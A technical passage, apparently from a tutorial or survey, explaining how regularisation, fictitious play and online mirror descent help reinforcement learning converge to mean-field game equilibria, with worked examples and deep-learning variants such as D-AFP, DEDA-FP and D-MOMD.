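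In the second game, firms choose how much to produce and how much raw material to order, while supply and demand set the price. Guo and colleagues combined smoothing with Q-learning and with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO. Both versions converged within about five outer iterations and reached similar equilibrium prices. Without smoothing, neither converged within 50 iterations. The Q-learning version fluctuated, while the TRPO version stayed near its starting point, far from equilibrium. The discount factor was only 0.2, so future rewards counted for little, which makes the game easier than most.

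They also tested the contraction condition directly by drawing random pairs of populations and comparing the distance between them before and after applying Γ once. The distance afterward was always less than 0.3 times the original. This is weak evidence because a random distribution over about a thousand state–action pairs is nearly always close to uniform, so almost all the sampled populations lead to the same average production and price. Such a test can easily miss the places where the best response jumps.

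### Deep Q-networks

Cui and Koeppl tested softmax responses and entropy regularisation on games of increasing difficulty, first with exact calculations. In an epidemic game lasting 50 steps, 60% of people start infected, and people choose between going out and social distancing. They lose 0.5 reward for each step of distancing and 1 for each step of infection. Plain fixed-point iteration cycled. At a temperature of 0.07, the softmax version produced a plausible pattern in which people distance while infections are high, then become indifferent between distancing and risking infection, and stop distancing just before the game ends.

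The best average exploitability with a uniform prior was about 0.281. The researchers reduced this to about 0.068 with "prior descent", which uses the policy from one completed run as the prior for the next. In the two-place game with a bonus and η = 1, the same procedure moves the share at A from 0.533 to 0.556 and then 0.570, approaching the true value of 0.6. Prior descent adds another loop around an already slow algorithm, so the researchers did not try it with neural networks.

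The deep learning experiments used a DQN trained against a fixed mean field, with the time step as part of its input. They applied a softmax to the DQN's outputs and estimated the next mean field by simulating up to 1,000 agents. These outputs were ordinary Q-values, because the exponentials in the regularised Bellman equation caused numerical problems when a network supplied the values. Every outer iteration required training a new DQN, which limited the epidemic game to 50 iterations and the largest game to 15. All results are averages over five runs.

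In the epidemic game, a positive temperature appeared to improve convergence and lower exploitability, but convergence required a higher temperature than with exact calculations. The researchers attribute this difference to noise and fewer iterations.

Training also failed to settle in the largest game, which has about 134 million states. Taxis start between two regions and collect passengers in either one, and crowded tiles cause traffic jams. Fares are 1 in one region and 1.2 in the other, so the fleet should divide between them, much as in the two-place game. But the learned policy kept switching between the regions, and none of the temperatures tried fixed this.

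A taxi has to make many precise moves to deliver a passenger, and a uniformly random driver has an exploitability of about 35. A temperature η high enough to soften the choice of region also makes the driving erratic, because it applies to every decision. The researchers found no temperature at which the algorithm both converged and performed well.

### What later researchers kept

Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Games*, cite Cui and Koeppl for the failure of fixed-point iteration, but object that their remedy, regularisation, secures convergence "at the cost of biasing the Nash equilibrium". They prefer methods that average over past behaviour, or that regularise towards the previous policy, which need not bias the equilibrium.

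In the random games of Magnino and colleagues, using a softmax sometimes made the results worse. They tested Boltzmann policy iteration, which applies a softmax to the Q-values of the current policy instead of the optimal Q-values. On the two types of game with 25 states, its average exploitability was about 0.95 and 0.93, compared with less than 0.001 for plain fixed-point iteration. A likely reason is that a softmax keeps giving probability to inferior actions, even where the best response is stable without smoothing.

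Regularisation remains useful for theory. Guo and colleagues note that it replaces their assumption about the best response with ordinary continuity and boundedness conditions on rewards and transitions, which nontrivial finite games can meet. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) extends contraction results based on regularisation, along with model-free learning, to games in which agents maximise their average reward per step instead of a discounted total.

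## How does averaging over past behaviour help?

Softmax methods stop the cycling by softening the agents' response, which also moves the equilibrium. Fictitious play keeps the exact best response but computes it against the average of all earlier mean fields instead of the latest one. George Brown introduced the method for ordinary games in 1951, and Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo adapted it to mean-field games in *Learning in Mean Field Games: The Fictitious Play* (2015).

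In a finite-horizon game, the algorithm starts from some mean-field flow and counts it as the first. Each later iteration k = 2, 3, ... has three steps:

1. compute a best response πᵏ to the average flow μ̄ᵏ⁻¹;
2. compute the flow μᵏ that arises when the whole population follows πᵏ;
3. add the new flow to the average, μ̄ᵏ = (1 − 1/k) μ̄ᵏ⁻¹ + (1/k) μᵏ.

The algorithm averages each time step separately, so the average for step 5 combines only the step-5 mean fields from different training iterations. This slows change across training but still lets the mean field change within an episode as much as the game requires. At iteration k, the new flow has weight 1/k, so at most 10% of the average population moves at the tenth iteration and at most 1% at the hundredth.

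### The two-place game again

In the two-place game, where plain fixed-point iteration cycled forever, fictitious play gives the following results from the same 60/40 start:

| Iteration | Share at A, latest response | Share at A, average | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 60% | 60% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 100% | 53.3% | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0% | 40% | 0.12 |
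| 5 | 100% | 52% | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0% | 49.6% | 0.004 |

The best responses still jump between the two places, but each jump moves the average less than the one before. After k iterations, the average share at A is 0.1/k above one half if k is odd and 0.4/k below if k is even. The error therefore shrinks roughly as 1/k, although it does not fall at every step.

The latest best response never improves. At iteration 100 it sends everybody to B and has an exploitability of 1, the same as at iteration 2. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) accordingly treats the averaged mean field as the main output of fictitious play, together with an averaged policy when one can be recovered.

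In a one-shot game, recovering the policy is trivial: each person goes to A with a probability equal to the average share. Games with several steps need more care. The survey by Laurière and colleagues points out that many policies can generate the same mean field, so it is generally hard to work back from a mean field to a policy. Fictitious play has the past policies available, and Perrin and colleagues combine them as follows:

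π̄ₜ(a | x) = Σᵢ μₜⁱ(x) πₜⁱ(a | x) / Σᵢ μₜⁱ(x)

The sums run over past iterations i. The formula weights each policy by the share of people at x at time t under that policy. Suppose that under one of two past policies, 40% of the people on the beach are at position 4 at step 2, and all of them move left. Under the other, only 10% are there, and all of them stay. The average policy at that position and time then moves left with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. An unweighted average would give 50% and produce the wrong distribution of people at the next step.

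A simpler way to get the same result is for each agent to draw one past policy at random at the start of the episode and follow it to the end. Both methods reproduce the average flow exactly if the transitions do not depend on the crowd. If they do, an old policy leads agents to different states when the crowd is different, so the algorithm has to run the average policy to find out which flow it produces.

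### When fictitious play converges

Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo proved convergence for potential games. In these games a single function of the mean field, the potential, rises whenever a small group of agents switches to something more rewarding. The two-place game is an example. If m is the share of agents at A, the potential is −(m² + (1 − m)²)/2. Its slope, 1 − 2m, is the reward at A minus the reward at B, and its maximum is at the equilibrium, m = 1/2.

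In such a game, fictitious play amounts to the Frank-Wolfe method, a standard optimisation algorithm. The method finds the point that maximises a linear approximation of the function being maximised, then moves part of the way towards it. In fictitious play, the best response is that point, and averaging makes the partial move. Fixed-point iteration moves all the way to the best response and overshoots the maximum.

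Many games have no potential. In 2020, Perrin and colleagues proved a result that needs only the Lasry–Lions monotonicity condition. They study an idealised version in which the average moves continuously, with the learning time t playing the part of the iteration number. Write φ(t) for the exploitability of the average policy. Two things affect it:

- The average moves towards the best response. If rewards stayed the same, this would reduce the possible gain at the rate φ/t.
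- The rewards change because the crowd moves. Monotonicity ensures that, on balance, the places where the crowd grows become less attractive. These are the places that the best response visits more than the average policy does, so its advantage shrinks further.

Together these give dφ/dt ≤ −φ/t. The product t·φ(t) never increases, so exploitability is at most φ(1)/t. The same rate holds with common noise if policies can depend on the shocks so far.

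The experiments used the ordinary step-by-step algorithm. On the beach with 100 positions, exploitability fell at about the predicted rate when backward induction supplied exact best responses, and more slowly with Q-learning. In a version with common noise, the bar closes halfway through the episode with probability one half. People moved away from the bar before it might close, then returned if it stayed open or spread out evenly if it closed.

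*Finite Mean Field Games* (Hadikhanloo and Silva, 2018) proves that the step-by-step algorithm converges in finite games under a similar monotonicity condition. Perrin and colleagues conjecture a rate of 1/√k for monotone games in general. At that rate, cutting exploitability to a tenth takes a hundred times as many iterations, compared with ten times as many at a rate of 1/k.

Averaging can converge faster with other step sizes. *High-dimensional Mean-Field Games by Particle-based Flow Matching* (2025) cites results for a version that gives the new flow a weight of p/(k + p), so that a larger p makes old behaviour fade sooner. The error then falls like 1/kᵖ, which was proved first for potential games and later for more general ones. The best p depends on how strongly convex the cost of moving is. These results concern continuous games in which the best response changes smoothly near the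 equilibrium. In the two-place game, every step still moves the average by about p/(2k), so a larger p only widens the swings.

Another recent analysis, *Learning controls in mean field games* (2026), obtains bounds that do not grow with the length of the game. Such bounds could help extend the analysis to games that never end, in which agents optimize their long-run average reward.

Averaging over past behaviour is not guaranteed to work in every game. *On the Convergence of Model Free Learning in Mean Field Games* (Elie, Pérolat and colleagues, 2019) cites Lloyd Shapley's 1964 result that fictitious play can fail even in simple two-player games. When people prefer to be where others are, fictitious play may converge to an equilibrium that depends on the starting split. For example, if the reward in the two-place game equals the share of people at the chosen place, a 60/40 split between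 A and B leads to average shares at A of 80%, then 87%, and eventually 100%, while a 40/60 split leads everyone to B.

The survey by Laurière and colleagues describes a method by Paul Muller and colleagues that avoids the monotonicity condition. The method also keeps all past best responses, but computes how best to mix them instead of weighting them equally. It provably reaches a Nash equilibrium in every finite mean-field game, though each iteration requires the extra step of computing the mixture.

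### Errors in the best response

These proofs mostly assume exact best responses, which deep reinforcement learning cannot supply. Elie and colleagues asked how the errors add up. Let εᵢ be the return that the i-th approximate best response loses compared with an exact one. For monotone games without random nudges, in which agents choose their displacement directly, they prove two bounds on the exploitability after n iterations. C stands for a constant, which may differ between the bounds:

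- (C/n) + (1/n) Σ εᵢ + (C/n) Σ dᵢ, where dᵢ is the distance between the flows that the approximate and exact best responses generate;
- εₙ + (C/n) + (1/n) Σ (i + 1) εᵢ + (C/n) Σ d′ᵢ, where d′ᵢ is the distance between the flows of successive approximate best responses.

In the first bound, errors in return are averaged, so if every best response loses 0.01, they contribute 0.01 to the exploitability however long the algorithm runs. But the approximate best response must also send the population to nearly the same places as the exact one, and reinforcement learning theory does not guarantee this. It can bound how much return a policy loses, but policies with equal returns may behave differently. In the two-place game, when the population is evenly split, going to A and going to B are both optimal, but they send the population to opposite places.

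The second bound needs no comparison between the approximate and exact behaviour, but it weights later errors more heavily. A constant loss of 0.01 contributes about 0.5 after 100 iterations and about 5 after 1,000. This contribution vanishes only if the errors shrink faster than 1/n. The bound also requires best responses to change little between iterations, which is plausible with continuous actions but false in the two-place game.

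Elie and colleagues work out what this would require of tabular Q-learning. The number of training steps at iteration n has to grow faster than n², so the best response at iteration 100 needs over 10,000 times as many steps as the one at iteration 1. No comparable result exists for neural networks, because nothing guarantees that more training will make their error arbitrarily small.

They also explain that if the exploitability is at most ε², then all but a share ε of the population, grouped by starting position, can gain at most ε by deviating. For example, an exploitability of 0.01 means that at least 90% of agents could gain at most 0.1.

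The experiment goes beyond the theorem. Agents move around a circle of length 1 with random nudges, prefer some places to others, and dislike crowds. A formula gives the exact equilibrium for the continuous-time game without discounting, in which the most crowded point is about 55 times as dense as the emptiest. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method for continuous actions, learned the best responses. Over the iterations, both the population density and the policy moved closer to this equilibrium. They could match it only approximately, because the learners had a discount factor of 0.95 and discrete time steps.

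### Why averaging weights does not work

When policies are stored as tables, the average policy can be calculated directly from the tables. Averaging the weights of past neural networks generally does not produce the average policy, because a network's output is not linear in its weights. A small example shows how large the error can be.

Averaging the weights of two networks that represent the same policy can produce a completely different policy. Suppose each network has one input x and two hidden units, each of which outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. In network 1, the first unit has input weight +1 and output weight +1, while the second has input weight −1 and output weight −1. The network always outputs x. For example, it outputs 3 − 0 when x = 3 and 0 − 3 when x = −3. Network 2 has the same two units in the opposite order, so it also outputs x. Averaging the two sets of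 weights makes every weight 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

Averaging the networks' outputs is also wrong when actions are continuous. If one past policy moves agents left around an obstacle and another moves them right, the average action moves them straight into it. Fictitious play requires a population in which half the agents go left and half go right.

### Keeping every policy

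The most direct solution is to store all the networks and let each agent draw one at random. *Mean Field Games Flock! The Reinforcement Learning Way* (Perrin, Laurière and colleagues, 2021) used this approach to model flocking. An agent's state is its position and velocity, and its action is its acceleration. Its reward falls when its velocity differs from that of the others, and a parameter β controls how much more its nearest neighbours count. The state has four dimensions for flight in two dimensions and six for flight in three. A table of the share of the population in each cell would be impractical, because dividing each of six dimensions into only 20 intervals would produce 64 million cells.

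The researchers represented the population with a normalising flow, a neural network that learns a probability distribution from samples. The name has nothing to do with the mean-field flow. The network transforms random numbers z from a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, into samples x = f(z). The transformation is invertible, so the density at any point x follows from the formula

p(x) = h(f⁻¹(x)) · |det ∂f⁻¹(x)/∂x|

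where h is the density of the simple distribution, and the second factor accounts for how much f stretches or compresses space around x. If f(z) = 2z + 1, for instance, the transformation doubles all distances, so the density at x = 1 is half the density of the bell curve at z = 0. Training adjusts f so that the observed samples become as probable as possible.

Each iteration of Flock'n RL trains a best response with SAC while the average population stays fixed. It then simulates the new policy and fits a normalising flow to the states that policy visits. Normalising flows are neural networks, so they cannot be averaged directly. Instead, the algorithm keeps the flows from every iteration, draws samples from each with equal probability, and fits one more flow to the mixture.

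The agents learned to flock. In one test, they were drawn to either of two parallel lines. They all moved in the same direction when every agent's velocity counted equally (β = 0), but formed two groups flying in opposite directions when the velocities of near neighbours dominated (β = 100). In six dimensions, the agents learned to fly between columns.

The evidence that these are equilibria is weaker. The exact best response is unknown, so the researchers estimated exploitability as the return of the newest SAC policy minus the average return of earlier policies against the same population. This estimate generally fell during training, but it is too low whenever SAC fails to find a profitable deviation. No convergence theorem applies either, because flocking rewards people for behaving alike, which violates monotonicity. A simple version had at least four equilibrium velocities, and the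 one the population reached depended on its initial velocities, or on chance when these had no bias. With the columns, different random seeds also gave different solutions.

Storage is a further problem. After K iterations, the method has stored K policy networks and K population models, and it never produces a single equilibrium policy. An agent needs the whole collection to behave like the average population.

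### Training one network on past behaviour

In 2022, Laurière and colleagues removed the need to store policies with Deep Average-network Fictitious Play (D-AFP). The idea comes from Neural Fictitious Self-Play, which Johannes Heinrich and David Silver developed for poker. Instead of combining the networks, D-AFP trains a new one to imitate what they did. Each iteration works as follows:

1. generate the mean-field flow of the current average policy;
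2. train a best response to this flow with a DQN that receives the time step as part of its input;
3. run the best response and add the resulting state–action pairs to a buffer;
4. train the average-policy network on the buffer by minimising the average of −log π̄(a | x), with the time included in x.

The last step is ordinary supervised learning, like training a classifier to predict a label. The loss is lowest when π̄(a | x) equals the proportion of pairs at x in which the agent chose a, which automatically gives the right weighting. In the earlier beach example, if 100 people followed each policy, the data would contain 40 pairs with a step left at position 4 and ten with a stay, so the network would learn to step left there 80% of the time.

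Old samples are harmless in the supervised buffer because, unlike an ordinary replay buffer, it contains no rewards that could go out of date. It records what past policies did, which is what the average policy has to reproduce. The DQN's separate replay buffer does contain rewards, but the mean field they depend on stays fixed during each best-response computation.

The researchers tested D-AFP on five problems: an epidemic, agents who try to stay near the population average, exploration of four rooms, a crowded maze, and three populations that chase one another. In the epidemic game, D-AFP's exploitability fell with training, while that of deep versions of fixed-point iteration, policy iteration and Boltzmann iteration did not. D-AFP also outperformed these three baselines in the four-room, population-average and three-population games. A mirror-descent method from the same paper converged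 faster than D-AFP.

These tests computed the mean field exactly from the known transition function to isolate the errors of the policy networks. They therefore do not show how well the method works when it must also estimate the population from samples. They also involved only finite sets of states and actions. D-AFP needs only one network after training, but the buffer grows in proportion to the number of iterations.

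### Learning the density as well

*Solving Continuous Mean Field Games* combines the average-policy network with a normalising flow. Its algorithm, Density-Enhanced Deep Average Fictitious Play (DEDA-FP), handles continuous states and actions in finite-horizon games. The mean field now changes from step to step, so the researchers use a conditional normalising flow, which takes the time t as an extra input and gives a separate density for each step. The loop is:

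1. train a best response to the current population model with SAC or PPO;
2. run this policy and add the times, states and actions to a buffer;
3. train the average-policy network on the buffer;
4. simulate the average policy and train the conditional normalising flow on the resulting trajectories, starting from the previous iteration's model.

At the end, the algorithm returns one policy and one model of the whole mean-field flow.

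The average-policy network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the action in each state, so it can only represent a single bell curve. If half the stored actions in some state are −0.3 and the other half are +0.3, the best-fitting bell curve peaks at 0, an action that no past policy chose, and more data would not correct this error. D-AFP is not restricted to a bell curve because its actions come from a finite list.

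#### Crowding at a point

A model of the density is most useful when the reward depends on how crowded the agent's exact location is. On the continuous beach, the reward contains the term −C₂μ(x), where μ(x) is the density at x. In a simulation with finitely many people, almost every point is empty, so the simulated positions do not directly give a density. Researchers usually estimate it by counting people nearby, either within a window or with weights that fall with distance.

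The width of the window is a compromise between noise and blur. Suppose 1,000 people are placed uniformly at random on a unit interval. A window of width 0.1 contains about 100 of them, and the count typically varies by about 10%. In a unit square, a window with sides of 0.1 contains only about ten people, and the count varies by about 30%. In six dimensions, a window with sides of 0.1 would contain someone only about once in a thousand attempts. A wider window reduces this noise but blurs the crowd density. Next to a wall, it may include people in the next room, so the agent is penalised for a crowd it cannot meet. The blurred reward defines a slightly different game, with a different equilibrium.

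A normalising flow calculates the density at x directly from its formula, without a window. The researchers chose it over generative adversarial networks and diffusion models because those can produce samples but do not directly give the density at a point. But if the reward depends only on the population's average position, a modest number of samples is enough and the density model adds little.

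#### The error bound

The convergence analysis extends the one by Elie and colleagues from one source of error to three:

- the best-response error, ε_br, is the return that the trained policy loses compared with an exact best response to the population model;
- the average-policy error, ε_sl, is the distance between the supervised network and the true average of the past policies;
- the distribution error, ε_cnf, is the distance between the normalising flow and the mean-field flow that the average policy really generates.

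Apart from an additional term for the distribution error, the paper bounds the exploitability after k iterations by

(1/k) Σ [(i + 1) ε_br + C₁(ε_sl + ε_cnf) + C₂/i]

The sum runs over i from 1 to k − 1, and the errors are those at iteration i + 1. The C₂/i terms reflect the shrinking steps of fictitious play, and their average goes to zero. Constant errors in the average policy and the distribution add a constant amount to the bound. As in the second bound of Elie and colleagues, ε_br is multiplied by i + 1, so the bound grows roughly in proportion to k if the best-response error stays constant. The theorem therefore guarantees a good approximate equilibrium only if the best responses keep improving. SAC and PPO may achieve this in practice, but there is no proof that they do.

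#### Three tests

The researchers compared DEDA-FP with two simpler versions of itself. One stores every past policy, as Flock'n RL does. The other trains an average-policy network but still estimates the crowd by simulation. They ran each method four times on each problem and reported the mean and standard deviation of the approximate exploitability.

In the continuous beach game, people start evenly spread between 0 and 1, the bar is at 0.5, and the game lasts ten steps. DEDA-FP produced a smoother distribution around the bar than the other two methods, and its exploitability was no worse. The simpler methods had to replace μ(x) with a blurred count, so the methods were not compared under exactly the same conditions.

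In the linear-quadratic game, agents on the interval from −1 to 1 are penalised for their distance from a target at 0.6, their distance from the population average, and the size of their movements. The population gathered near the target over 20 steps. Exploitability quickly fell close to zero. The learned action was roughly linear in the agent's position, as theory predicts for such games, except at positions that almost no agents visit late in the episode. The population affects the reward only through its average, so this game tests the average-policy network more than the density model.

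The four-room problem depends most on the density. Agents start in a small square in the top left corner of a walled area and have 20 steps to spread out. Their reward includes the negative logarithm of the density at their location, so they gain by moving to emptier places. Over a long enough horizon, the population should become uniform. In DEDA-FP's solution, the population spread through all four rooms. DEDA-FP's final exploitability was comparable to that of the simpler methods.

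DEDA-FP's clearest advantage was its sampling speed. It generated 5,000 trajectories of the four-room population more than ten times as fast as either of the other methods. In ten seconds of sampling, it could represent the population with ten times as many agents as the version that relies on simulation. These times are for sampling from a finished model and exclude training the normalising flow in each iteration.

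The researchers acknowledge that they lack a complete theory of the algorithm, mainly because training deep networks is hard to analyse. They leave common noise, several interacting populations and real-world applications to future work. They also note that approximate exploitability depends on how the environment is approximated. An error in the population model changes the rewards used to judge the policy, so a method can score well on a game that differs slightly from the intended one.

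## How does limiting each policy change help?

In fictitious play, each new best response counts for less than the one before, so the average population changes more and more slowly. Online mirror descent keeps a constant step size but limits how far each update can move the policy. Agents shift some probability towards the actions that currently do better, instead of switching to the best one. Saeed Hadikhanloo brought this method from optimisation to mean-field games in 2017. *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent* (Perolat, Perrin and colleagues, 2021) extended it to several interacting populations and to common noise.

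In a finite-horizon game, the algorithm keeps a running total q(x, a) for every time step, state and action. The total usually starts at zero, which makes the first policy uniform. Iteration k then has four steps:

1. compute the mean-field flow μᵏ that the current policy πᵏ generates;
2. evaluate the policy by computing Qᵏ(x, a), the expected return of an agent that takes action a in state x and follows πᵏ afterwards, with the flow fixed at μᵏ;
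3. add the result to the running total, qᵏ⁺¹ = qᵏ + Qᵏ/τ;
4. apply a softmax to get the next policy, πᵏ⁺¹(a | x) = exp(qᵏ⁺¹(x, a)) / Σ exp(qᵏ⁺¹(x, a′)).

The last two steps amount to multiplying each action's old probability by exp(Qᵏ(x, a)/τ) and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A larger τ therefore changes the policy less.

In the earlier two-place game, with τ = 1 and 60% of people at A, the Q-values are −0.6 for A and −0.4 for B, and the odds of A against B are 1.5. The update multiplies these odds by exp(−0.2), or about 0.82, which gives 1.23 and puts 55.1% of people at A. The next two iterations give 52.6% and 51.3%, so each step roughly halves the distance to an even split.

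### Cost and speed

Computing a best response requires finding the highest Q-value at every next state, whereas evaluating the current policy only requires averaging the Q-values under that policy. Laurière and colleagues note that evaluation takes less computation because it avoids the search for the best action. With neural networks, computing a best response also requires training long enough to solve a whole decision problem.

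Mirror descent also needs about half as much memory as fictitious play. A tabular version stores one running total and one mean-field flow, whereas fictitious play stores the latest best response, the average policy, and a flow for each.

Mirror descent's constant step size matters most in long runs. In the two-place game, fictitious play is still 0.4 percentage points from equilibrium at iteration 100, while mirror descent with τ = 1 is within about 0.01 points after ten iterations. Mirror descent also uses its latest policy directly, without computing an average policy.

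### How large a step is safe?

In the two-place game, we can work out exactly when mirror descent becomes unstable. Let m be the share of people at A and ℓ = ln(m/(1 − m)) the logarithm of the odds, which is zero at the even split. The reward at A minus the reward at B is 1 − 2m, so one iteration gives

ℓ′ = ℓ − (2m − 1)/τ

Near the even split, m is approximately 1/2 + ℓ/4. Substituting this gives

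ℓ′ ≈ (1 − 1/(2τ)) ℓ

At τ = 1 the deviation halves each time, and at τ = 1/2 it almost disappears in one step. Below 1/2 the factor is negative, so the population overshoots and approaches equilibrium from alternating sides. Below 1/4 the factor is less than −1, and small deviations grow. The table shows the share of people at A:

| Iteration | τ = 1 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
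| 1 | 55.1% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| 2 | 52.6% | 54.3% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 51.3% | 47.2% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 50.6% | 51.9% | 81.0% |

At τ = 0.2 the population ends up alternating between about 86% and 14%. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves a more general version of this result for traffic split between two identical roads, where the delay on each road is the p-th power of its share of the traffic. The even split becomes unstable when 1/τ exceeds 2ᵖ⁺¹/p, which is 4 for p = 1, and the traffic then ends up alternating between two other splits.

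*The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) shows that when the equilibrium splits traffic unevenly between two roads, enough growth in total traffic always leads to chaos. More traffic lengthens travel times, which has the same effect as a larger step. The two-place game with a bonus of 0.2 at A follows the same equations, so it also becomes chaotic if τ is small enough.

No value of τ is safe for every game, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving τ. In randomly generated games, Perolat and colleagues found that learning consistently converged quickly with a step size 1/τ of 0.1, but was sometimes unstable with a step size of 1. In a game with 10,000 time steps, where returns can be far larger, they used 0.0001.

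### What the proofs cover

Perolat and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised version in which the policy changes continuously. They measure how far the current policy π is from an equilibrium policy π\* with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero only if the distributions p and q are the same. To get the total distance, they sum KL(π\*‖π) over all states and time steps, weighting each state by the share of the population there at equilibrium.

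Write μ\* for the equilibrium flow and μ^π for the flow that π generates. The distance then changes at the rate

[J(π, μ\*) − J(π\*, μ\*)] + [J(π, μ^π) + J(π\*, μ\*) − J(π, μ\*) − J(π\*, μ^π)]

The first bracket cannot be positive, because π\* is a best response to μ\*. The second bracket, which is the same combination of returns used to show that the equilibrium flow is unique under strict monotonicity, cannot be positive in a monotone game. The distance therefore never increases, and if the monotonicity is strict, it keeps falling until the policy reaches equilibrium.

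This proof gives no convergence rate and does not cover finite step sizes. The two-place game is strictly monotone, yet mirror descent cycles in it at τ = 0.2.

In *Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games*, Isobe, Abe and Ariu (2024) prove a convergence result for finite steps by adding a penalty for departing from a fixed reference policy. If the steps are small enough, the distance to the equilibrium of this penalised game shrinks by a constant factor at each iteration, so reaching an error of ε takes a number of iterations proportional to ln(1/ε). They report that the best earlier result of this kind, from *Last-iterate Convergence in Regularized Graphon Mean Field Game* (2024), needed a number proportional to 1/ε.

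The penalty shifts the equilibrium roughly in proportion to the penalty's weight. To remove the shift, Isobe and colleagues replace the reference policy with the equilibrium they have just found, solve the new penalised game, and repeat. They prove that the resulting policies converge to the set of true equilibria even if the monotonicity is not strict, provided that each penalised game is solved exactly.

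The practical version takes a limited number of mirror-descent steps before each replacement of the reference policy. On the ring-shaped beach, its exploitability kept falling, whereas the version with a fixed reference policy did not find the equilibrium accurately. The paper gives no convergence rate for the practical version.

### Exact computation on very large games

Perolat and colleagues ran the ordinary step-by-step algorithm with known rewards and transitions, so their experiments test mirror descent without any errors from learning.

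One game models the evacuation of a 20-floor building. Each floor has 200 × 200 cells and two staircases in opposite corners. People earn a reward of 10 for each step on the bottom floor, and they dislike crowds. Because the policy depends on time, each combination of cell and time step counts as a separate state, which gives 8 billion states over 10,000 time steps. In the solution, people went down, but not all of them took the shortest path. Mirror descent converged faster than both the usual form of fictitious play and a damped form that gives every new best response the same weight.

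The largest game has common noise. People move on a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 cells towards a point of interest, which shifts five times, once every 200 steps, towards a randomly chosen corner. The policy has to depend on the shifts so far, which have 1,365 possible histories, including incomplete ones. Multiplying by 200 steps and a million cells gives 273 billion states. With four actions, that makes about 1.1 trillion state-action pairs.

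In the computed solution, the crowd followed the point of interest closely. Mirror descent needed 5 terabytes of memory for this game, and fictitious play would have needed 10, so the researchers compared the two methods only on a smaller version.

Other tests used populations that chase one another in a circle and random games with up to 20,000 states. With a suitable step size, mirror descent reduced exploitability faster in both, but it did poorly on the random games in *Bench-MFG*.

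### Replacing the sum of Q-networks

Adding the weights of two Q-networks doesn't add their outputs, for the same reason that averaging the weights of policy networks fails. An agent could keep every past network and add up the outputs, but after 100 iterations it would have to run 100 networks for each decision. Wu, Laurière and colleagues (2025), in *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise*, reject this as extremely inefficient. The agent could instead train one network to represent the sum, but Laurière and colleagues point out that this requires approximating both the newest Q-function and the total.

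Their solution relies on the fact that the current policy already records the sum. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

τ ln πᵏ(a | x) = τqᵏ(x, a) − τ ln Σ exp(qᵏ(x, a′))

If the total started at zero, τqᵏ is the sum of all earlier Q-functions. The last term is the same for every action in a given state, and adding the same number to every action's value does not affect a softmax. The algorithm can therefore replace the stored sum with the logarithm of the latest policy:

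Q̃ᵏ(x, a) = Qᵏ(x, a) + τ ln πᵏ(a | x)

A softmax of Q̃ᵏ/τ gives exactly the policy πᵏ⁺¹ of mirror descent. The second step of the two-place example, from 55.1% to 52.6%, confirms this. To start with 60% at A, the running total has to begin at ln 0.6 for A and ln 0.4 for B:

| Method | Value for A | Value for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | −0.511 − 0.600 − 0.551 = −1.662 | −0.916 − 0.400 − 0.449 = −1.765 | 0.103 |
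| Latest Q-value plus ln π | −0.551 − 0.596 = −1.147 | −0.449 − 0.801 = −1.250 | 0.103 |

Only the difference between A and B matters, and a difference of 0.103 puts 52.6% of people at A.

In a game with several time steps, a network can learn Q̃ directly. Substituting Q = Q̃ − τ ln π into the Bellman equation for the current policy gives

Q̃ₜ(x, a) = r(x, a, μₜ) + τ ln πₜ(a | x) + E[Q̃ₜ₊₁(x′, a′) − τ ln πₜ₊₁(a′ | x′)]

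where E is the average over next states x′ and over actions a′ that the current policy chooses there. The subtraction cancels the logarithm inside Q̃ₜ₊₁, which would otherwise add to the return at every later step. Nino Vieillard and colleagues introduced this technique for single agents in 2020 as Munchausen reinforcement learning, after the baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

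### Why the equilibrium does not shift

The logarithm of a policy also appears in entropy regularisation, but there it changes the solution. The difference lies in the reference policy. In each state, the mirror-descent update chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a | x) Qᵏ(x, a) − τ KL(π‖πᵏ)

The penalty applies to moves away from the previous policy, so it vanishes once the policy stops changing. Entropy regularisation instead penalises distance from a fixed reference policy, so its penalty remains even after the algorithm has converged.

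In the two-place game with a bonus of 0.2 at A, entropy regularisation with η = 1 left 53.3% of people at A instead of 60%. Mirror descent with τ = 1 starts from an even split and approaches 60%, with the share at A rising to 55.0%, 57.5% and 58.7% in successive updates. Laurière and colleagues describe prior descent, which occasionally updates the reference policy, as a first step towards their method.

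Exact equivalence causes a numerical problem. As the probability of a bad action approaches zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, so the network would have to represent numbers of ever larger magnitude. The algorithm therefore multiplies the added logarithm by a factor λ between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to applying mirror descent to a game with entropy regularisation at temperature (1 − λ)τ, so a small bias returns. With λ = 0.9 and τ = 1 in the game with the bonus, the share at A settles at about 58.3%.

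Even with this bias, the method improves on a plain softmax response, whose single temperature η determines both the bias and the stability. The softmax response would need η = 0.1 to have an equally small bias, and at that temperature its iteration cycles. Mirror descent uses separate parameters, so τ controls the step size and λ can keep the bias small.

### Deep mirror descent compared with fictitious play

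In each iteration, Deep Munchausen Online Mirror Descent (D-MOMD) generates the mean-field flow of the current policy, trains a Q-network against that fixed flow, and takes a softmax of the network's outputs to get the next policy. The training is much like a DQN's, except that the target includes the logarithm of the previous policy and averages over next actions instead of taking the maximum. Unlike D-AFP, the deep version of fictitious play, D-MOMD does not need a buffer that grows with every iteration.

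Wu and colleagues later changed the target in a version whose policy also observes the population. The new target averages over the actions of a periodically updated copy of the policy being trained, because using the previous iteration's policy made learning less stable.

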